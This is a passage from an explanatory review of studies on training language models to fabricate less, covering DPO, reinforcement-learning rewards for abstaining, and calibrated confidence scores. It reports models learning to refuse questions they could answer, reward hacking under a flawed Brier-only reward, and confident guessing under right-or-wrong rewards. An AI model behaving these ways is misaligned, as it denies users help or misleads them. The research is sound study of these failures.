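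The benefit was smaller for the other models on AlpacaEval too. F-DPO lowered the rate in four of the seven models and raised it in three, though by only 0.1 points in two of those three. Ordinary DPO raised it in six.

GPT-4o mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to produce answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they didn't reflect only factual accuracy. In one example, GPT-4o mini scored an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer encouraged illegal hacking, and scored a refusal 9. A model could therefore improve its score by refusing harmful requests more often.

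### What the preference pairs teach

Reversing the pairs gives the clearest evidence that the ranking of answers matters. This correction alone lowered the hallucination rate in all five models compared with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO had harmed four of them, but with the pairs reversed, Llama 3 8B ended about where it started and the other three improved slightly or clearly. Along with Wen and colleagues' perfect-reward control, this suggests that much of the damage comes from ranking false answers above true ones.

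In Lin and colleagues' pilot, the model became less accurate after DPO even though the preferred biographies were much more accurate than the rejected ones. DPO worked better in that pilot, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments, when the model had written both answers. The model could then improve by favoring accurate statements it already sometimes made, without having to produce details it had never learned.

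F-DPO complicates this explanation, because its preferred answers came from a public dataset and probably contained facts that some of the models didn't know. It may have helped anyway because many of its rejected answers were copies of correct ones with a few errors added. The two answers in such a pair have nearly the same length and style, so the model can't satisfy the preference merely by sounding better informed. The different tests could also explain the result. FActScore checks each claim in a biography, while GPT-4o mini gave one score to a whole answer and may have missed errors about obscure subjects.

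Ordinary DPO can reinforce false claims even when a pair of answers is ranked correctly, because it raises the probability of the whole preferred answer. If one biography contains 15 correct claims and 21 false ones, and another contains 13 correct and 23 false, DPO reinforces all 21 false claims in the better one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling individual sentences, so the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

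## Reinforcement learning with and without credit for abstaining

If the checker has the correct answer, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't favour convincing falsehoods, but it still gives no credit for abstaining. Several groups have trained copies of the same model with and without that credit, and their results show what the right-or-wrong reward does and how well the alternatives work.

### Problems that have no answer

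In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but rewarded only correct answers.

The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained maths problems with missing or contradictory information. The third, SelfAware, contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located. All four models declined less often after training. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of one maths set before training and 8% after. Most of the other rates were 0 or 1% after training, though they had not been very high before it either.

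As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a key condition. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary right-or-wrong training, then the result with the replacements.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined (UMWP) | Unanswerable factual questions declined (SelfAware) | Accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy on competition maths (AMC23) |
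|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The eight-point fall on AMC23 amounts to only about three problems, because the test has just 40. The smallest model lost ten points there even though it had barely learned to decline, which suggests that over-refusal isn't the whole explanation. On another maths test, with 500 problems, only the Llama model lost accuracy, by three points.

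The SelfAware result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used only the dataset's unanswerable questions. All five of their tests with answerable questions were about maths, so they didn't test for over-refusal on ordinary factual questions. One of their models scored 99% on SelfAware, but a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Recognizing that nobody can answer a question is also a different skill from recognizing that one hasn't learned a particular fact.

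The reward still gives no credit for declining a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model. Suppose a model can't tell which of its problems are unanswerable, a share u of them are, and its answers to the rest are right with probability p. Declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so answering is better when

p > u/(1 − u)

With 10% unanswerable problems, the model should guess whenever p is above 11%. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50% it should never guess. This may be why larger shares of unanswerable problems made the models decline more but often lowered their accuracy. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 7B declined about 95% of the unanswerable test questions, but its average accuracy on the maths tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

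### A separate reward for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards abstention on any question. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention, which is equivalent to a right-or-wrong reward.

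Both versions use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the right-or-wrong reward scores them equally, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward gives the abstention the higher advantage.

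The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions. The models answered some questions, either from memory or with retrieved documents in the prompt, and declined the rest.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32% right, 53% wrong | 37% right, 63% wrong | 31% right, 21% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, from memory | 23% right, 61% wrong | 29% right, 71% wrong | 19% right, 13% wrong |
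| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 38% right, 54% wrong | 52% right, 48% wrong | 44% right, 19% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with documents | 39% right, 47% wrong | 48% right, 50% wrong | 38% right, 15% wrong |

Right-or-wrong training almost eliminated abstention in every case. When the models answered from memory, they gave nine or ten more wrong answers per 100 questions after training, and only five or six more right ones. When Llama was given documents, it gave fewer wrong answers after training, probably because it learned to use the documents better. Right-or-wrong training can therefore reduce wrong answers overall if the model gains enough accuracy to make up for its lost abstentions.

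*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and found a similar split. Right-or-wrong training again reduced abstention to zero. Llama 3.1 8B had declined only 6% of the questions before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55% to 44%. Qwen 2.5 7B had declined 33%, and its wrong answers rose from 45% to 63%.

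These experiments extend Kang and colleagues' result with abstention rewards from Llama 2 7B to newer models and more sets of factual questions.

The copy trained with the right-or-wrong reward is the best baseline for measuring how many right answers TruthRL loses, since it shows how many questions the model could answer after the same amount of training. Compared with that copy, the three-valued reward led to between 29 and 58 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and between 6 and 10 fewer right ones. TruthRL's Llama model also rarely abstained on school maths, declining only 3% of problems and solving 85%, while a copy trained by relabelling unfamiliar questions as "I don't know" declined 91%.

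Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, the set they trained on, Llama gave these results with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But they scored the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

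### Blanket refusal

The three-valued reward can also make a model far too cautious. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B trained with this reward declined 83% of Natural Questions and answered only 12% correctly, whereas the copy trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 37% correctly. They report that models trained with the three-valued reward often end up declining every question.

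They trace this to early in training, when most of the groups from which the model learns anything about abstaining contain abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. Abstaining therefore repeatedly gets a positive advantage before the model has had much chance to find right answers. Once the model abstains every time, all the rewards in each group are equal and learning stops.

A model can learn to refuse all questions, including those it knows well. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tested it on 500 other easy questions, which it got right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training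 steps.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. The model had evidently learned from the hard questions to decline the easy ones too.

One might expect the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent this. Che and colleagues show why it doesn't. Let π be the probability of answering a question and v the log-odds of answering, ln(π/(1 − π)). In their simplest case, training pushes v by an amount proportional to

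π(1 − π) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average score for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor outside the brackets weakens the reward and the penalty equally. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. So once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the points it could earn on easy questions nor the penalty has much effect.

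Developers could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

A single run with Qwen 2.5 7B recovered and began answering easy questions again, but only after more than 6,000 steps. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, saw a faster recovery when they trained Qwen 3 1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers. The model declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

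Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided a collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions may have been easy enough, especially when documents were provided, for answering to earn a positive reward on average.

Several newer methods adjust the reward to the question. Gao and colleagues' KARL checks whether any answer in the group sampled for a question is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, part of the data uses a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. On Natural Questions, Llama trained with KARL answered 43% of questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 35% and 12% when trained with the three-valued reward.

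KARL's weakness is that it treats one lucky guess as knowledge. If a model writes eight answers, each with a 10% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one is right. When that happens, KARL penalizes an honest "I don't know" as heavily as a false answer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a more gradual rule to train models that search for information. It estimates the model's chance of answering correctly, p, and sets the reward for declining at 1 − p, minus a penalty if the model is declining too many questions overall. Without that penalty, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when p is below 50%. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also adapt training to the difficulty of the question, so developers don't have to set a penalty by hand.

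The opposite failure is that the model never starts to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that rewards for abstaining worked on multiple-choice medical questions but not on open-ended ones, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it, a problem Schulman and Goldberg foresaw. On the medical questions, the effect varied by model. As the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3, the small Granite 3.3 2B went from almost never declining to always declining. At 0.3, Qwen 3 4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

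### A penalty for each use

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen 3.5 4B on maths problems, each with a different penalty. The table shows three of them. Its last two columns give the total score on 100 problems if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
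|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved wrong answers while losing only one right answer in 100. Raising it to 10 prevented three or four more wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones. That would be a bad trade for a homework helper, though it might be a good one where a single error is very harmful.

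A developer could offer several models and let users choose. A single model that follows a penalty stated in the prompt would be simpler, but ordinary models don't do this reliably. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models school maths problems with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models hardly ever abstained, and their error rates barely changed.

Training one model on many penalties proved difficult too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, stated a different guessing threshold, t, in each training prompt and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The model did not adjust to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers then switched to rewards based on stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a similar model, whose abstention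 rate varied by only 8 percentage points with the stated penalty, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose half the responses in a group are abstentions and half are wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are the same. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions retain direct information about the size of the penalty, and these were rare.

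The same division can undermine a fixed penalty. Che and colleagues calculate that when a model already declines almost every time, any penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A developer who wanted the model to answer only when at least 82% sure would then be training it to answer when at least 50% sure.

He and colleagues removed the division, but large penalties, such as 99 for a threshold of 99%, then dominated training. They multiplied all rewards for a given threshold t by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. When b is 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, which keeps the penalty below 1 without changing the guessing threshold.

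With these changes, a single model learned to follow the threshold stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions Qwen 3 4B declined from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy stayed within a percentage point of that of a copy trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

The method did much less for obscure facts, where fabrication matters most. On SimpleQA Verified, where the model knew only about 5% of the answers, the accuracy of the answers it chose to give fell short of the stated threshold by 38 points on average, compared with 39 for the copy with the right-or-wrong reward. He et al. suggest that such control can do little when the model lacks the facts.

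### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards need a grader that has the right answer. TruthRL used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced this grader with a rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording.

A short calculation shows why grading errors matter so much. Under TruthRL's reward, if the grader accepts only a share g of right answers and rejects all wrong ones, answering is worthwhile only when

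p > 1/(2g)

If g is 60%, the model should answer only when it is at least 83% sure. If g is 50% or less, it should never answer. A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If the grader accepts all right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the model should answer when its confidence is above (1 − 2f)/(2 − 2f). This threshold is 37.5% when f is 20%, and it falls to zero when f reaches 50%. The people who graded answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task accepted well over half of the wrong ones after RLHF. With graders like these, a model would do best to guess every time, despite the penalty.

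### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

Grading is harder for long answers, which rarely have a single reference to check against. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore, which works like FActScore but checks claims against web search results. The researchers cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to use during training.

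As with FActScore, a model can raise its share of true claims by saying very little. It can also do so by changing the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers therefore combined three rewards:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

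F is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different values of the weights λ and μ, and tested them on six sets of questions that call for long answers. A separate judge, GPT-4o, compared their answers with the original model's.

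| Rewards used | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 44% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 75% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 52% |
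| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 46% |

Rewarding accuracy alone didn't reduce the amount of correct information here. One reason may be the 1 added to T, so that a single true claim scores only 0.5 while ten score 0.91. The main problem was irrelevance. Adding a reward for detail made it worse, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The relevance reward fixed this with little loss of accuracy, and the researchers' main model uses it without the detail reward.

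That model made half as many unsupported claims as the original and a larger number of supported ones. Most methods that make a model abstain do less well. However, VeriScore provided both the reward and the final measurements, and no humans checked the results.

The reward still doesn't favour admitting ignorance. A bare "I don't know" contains no claims, so its accuracy score is 0, while a single guess with probability p of being true scores p/2 on average. In a longer answer, adding a claim raises the expected accuracy score only if

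p > F/(T + 1)

which is roughly the share of the answer's existing claims that are true. The model therefore has good reason to leave a doubtful detail out of an otherwise accurate answer. But if it knows almost nothing about the subject, F is close to zero and nearly any guess improves the score.

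## Training models to state accurate confidence

Rewards for abstaining train a model to either answer or say "I don't know", usually based on a confidence threshold that the developer fixes before training. Developers can instead train the model to always answer and state the probability that its answer is right. Readers, or a program acting for them, can then apply their own threshold. This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, so the reward has to favour accurate ones.

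### Scores that reward an honest probability

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is called proper if the expected score is highest when the stated probability is the true one. Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose a model's score is its stated confidence when it is right and 1 minus that confidence when it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.52 on average and stating 100% scores 0.60, so the rule rewards overstating confidence. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C reward, which is also linear in the stated confidence, has the same flaw.

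The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability, q, and the outcome. The penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Honesty therefore gives the lowest penalty.

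Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the right-or-wrong reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

The rule also favours the answer most likely to be right. When the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being correct, p, the expected reward is p², so an answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. This depends on the reward for correctness. Under the Brier penalty alone, the 60% answer, stated with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible score.

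Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models exploit this loophole. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on questions about supplied documents, but removed some of the documents. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
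| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right-or-wrong minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right-or-wrong minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets tested. Models trained with such flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. If the penalty is doubled, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. Accuracy under the doubled penalty fell proportionally more on harder questions.

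Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking. If the aim is to prevent fabrication, though, "Unknown" is a good reply to a question the model would probably get wrong. But the reward treats "Unknown" and a deliberate falsehood alike, as wrong answers with no confidence. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

### RLCR within and outside its training domain

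Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

The calibration gap is again the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy. In the last column, 50% is no better than random.

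| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 54% |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Other tests, base model | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Other tests, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

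For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and the calibration gap add up to about 100 in both settings. This suggests it claimed to be almost certain of nearly every answer. Its gap on HotpotQA was smaller than the base model's because more of its answers were right. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the gap grew.

RLCR halved the gap on unfamiliar kinds of question, but the remaining 21 points is still a large error. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a second experiment, where models were trained on maths, RLCR left a gap of 10 points on maths and 25 on other subjects. The right-or-wrong reward left gaps of 26 and 49 points.

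RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had a HotpotQA gap of just 9 points. Asking the right-or-wrong model for the same analysis reduced its gap only from 37 to 34 points.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 37 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

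### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, close the loophole differently. The model first writes its answer, and the reward then applies only to the confidence that follows. They use a logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This rule is also proper, because the expected score

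p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores −0.67 on average, 90% scores −0.98 and 99% scores −1.85. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so the researchers cap the values just short of 0 and 1.

One study trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Before training, the model mostly chose 8 or above. Training cut the calibration gap from 35 points to 2 and raised the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one from 59% to 86%. Leng and colleagues' two corrections left gaps of 33 and 36 points on the same test.

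Accuracy was 63.1% both before and after training, so the model still gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it was much better at warning that those answers might be wrong.

The skill transferred unevenly. On medical exam questions, the gap fell from 45 to 11 points. On common-sense questions, it stayed at about 28 or 29 points, although the ranking of right and wrong answers improved from 54% to 64%.

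Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answers were correct. The classifier achieved a gap of 2 points and a ranking score of 82% on TriviaQA, so the model already contained much of the information it needed to state accurate confidence but had not learned to report it.

### Does supervised fine-tuning preserve calibration?

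In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) naturally produces calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) distort it. When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, they measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. For other tasks, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

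Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some kind of question are correct, and the model is trained to say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each answer is correct. If it learns by imitating accurate verdicts, its loss is lowest when it gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. If it learns by reinforcement and earns one point for each accurate verdict, saying "Yes" 60% of the time earns 0.52 points on average, while always saying "Yes" earns 0.60. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability towards 100%. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO has a similar effect because it rewards widening the difference between preferred and rejected answers.

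They tested this by giving Qwen 3 4B Instruct further training of each kind on the same data. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 80.6% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 78.5% |

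SFT was clearly best, but the other two methods also reduced the calibration gap slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can repair poor calibration, but not that reinforcement learning caused it.

The SFT data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The next-token loss on a "Yes" or "No" label is the logarithmic scoring rule, so training on these questions also trained the model's confidence. Ordinary SFT on a contractor's answers has no such labels, so the results don't show that it would keep a model's confidence accurate, especially about facts the model hasn't learned.

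### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can have a small calibration gap and still give useless confidence scores. Model A from the earlier example has learned the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 60, getting six of those right. It is perfectly calibrated if it gives 100% confidence for the answers it has learned and 10% for its guesses. Giving 46% for every answer would also make it perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the scores to tell which answers were guesses.

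RLCR's reward does distinguish these cases, averaging 0.41 for the informative numbers and 0.21 for the constant one. Training may still get stuck with the model stating nearly the same confidence every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three existing models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. After RLCR training, one of these models, Qwen 3 8B, had a smaller calibration gap but was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

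This happens because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. Wang and colleagues show that training pushes a model towards or away from a number in proportion to the probability that the model chooses it. If a model says "95%" almost every time, it gets very little training on "20%". Damani and colleagues may have had better results because they started from a base model instead of a finished reasoning model.

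Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own result, 1 or 0. If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one, so the average target is still 40%. The training data contains the same number of examples for each target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers. Starting from this model improved calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

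Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and they train the two separately. Their argument is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes what the best possible model would do, not how easily training can reach it. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a Brier-based reward but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

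### Long answers with many claims

If most claims in a biography are solid and a few are guesses, a single confidence percentage doesn't show which are which. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score for each claim lets a program keep some claims and look up evidence for others.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, using a logarithmic reward. On biographies of 183 people, the calibration gap was 24 points when they only prompted the model for scores, 11 after reinforcement learning and 6 after DPO. In each DPO pair, both answers had the same text, but the preferred one had scores based on fact-checking and the rejected one had random wrong scores.

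The method penalizes misplaced confidence in false sentences, but not the sentences themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before, so the false sentences remained, usually with lower confidence scores.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, go further by letting low confidence remove a claim. Their system, CURE, works as follows:

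1. The model reasons about the question and notes what it is unsure of.
2. It lists its claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A filter drops claims below a chosen threshold.
4. The model writes the answer from the remaining claims and shows the confidence next to each.

Liu and Wang first tried to train accuracy and confidence together, with a reward based on correctness and the Brier score. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They explain that most claims became correct during training, so uniformly high confidence was an easy way to earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning also compared whole answers, whose rewards differed mainly because of their claims rather than their confidence scores.

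The joint reward had another weakness. With the per-claim penalty of 0.6 used in the main experiments, even a false claim stated with 0% confidence would add 0.4 points. Its failure therefore doesn't show that every joint reward would fail.

CURE trains a model's confidence scores and its claims separately. It first uses DPO on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence scores, then reinforcement learning that affects only the claims. In this last stage, a true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

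The share of correct claims in biographies by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the model trained with Chen and colleagues' factuality reward. Liu and Wang report that coverage stayed competitive with the original model's on a separate test, and that raising the filter's threshold increases accuracy but reduces coverage.

The confidence scores improved less consistently. On general factual questions, the chance that a correct claim scored higher than a false one rose from 54% to 67%. On biographies, it was 68%, compared with 69% for the original model's token probabilities. Some of CURE's gain in accuracy must therefore come from writing better claims rather than from recognizing bad ones.

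### From an honest number to fewer fabrications

An assistant can honestly report 20% confidence that the Ostrel footbridge opened in 1931 and still have given a false date. RLCR rewards such a guess more than abstaining, because an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.04, while "I don't know" with 0% confidence gets zero. Accurate confidence prevents fabrication only if a low number leads the assistant to abstain or the reader plainly sees it.

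The link to abstention is simple in principle. Wu and colleagues start with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which makes t the guessing threshold. They assume that the model abstains whenever its stated confidence, q, is below t. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

2q − q² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

This is exactly RLCR's reward. Training with it in effect covers every threshold at once, so a user can choose one afterwards without retraining the model. For the model with 40 reliable answers and 60 guesses, a 50% threshold would remove all 54 wrong answers and six correct guesses, provided the model states 10% confidence for each guess. If it states 46% for every answer, the same threshold would remove them all.

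Wu and colleagues applied such thresholds to a version of Qwen 3 4B trained on maths. On hard competition problems, abstaining raised the log ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.81, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio itself rose by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. These are improvements over each model's own starting ratio, so they don't show that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5.

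The small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. But a model that gets nearly everything wrong can be well calibrated by always stating very low confidence. If users applied a confidence threshold, such a model would decline almost every question, which is honest but not very helpful.

Low confidence can also trigger a search. Xie and colleagues had their SFT model look up documents for TriviaQA questions when its confidence was below 70%. It searched for 58% of the questions, which raised its accuracy by 18.8 points, almost as much as the 19.8 points gained by searching for every question. The original model's confidence was so often near 0 or 100% that moving the threshold from 10% to 90% raised the share of questions it searched for only from 25% to 31%.

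In long answers, removing a doubtful claim can make the surrounding text incoherent, so Wu and colleagues leave such claims in place and highlight them. Highlighting helped less than declining to answer, with a logarithmic gain of 0.18, and its benefit depends on readers noticing it.

Some evidence suggests that readers heed expressions of doubt. People in Zhou and colleagues' experiment chose to look up most hedged answers, and those in the puzzle experiment accepted far fewer wrong moves when the messages were hedged. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that the danger of overconfidence also extends beyond English speakers.

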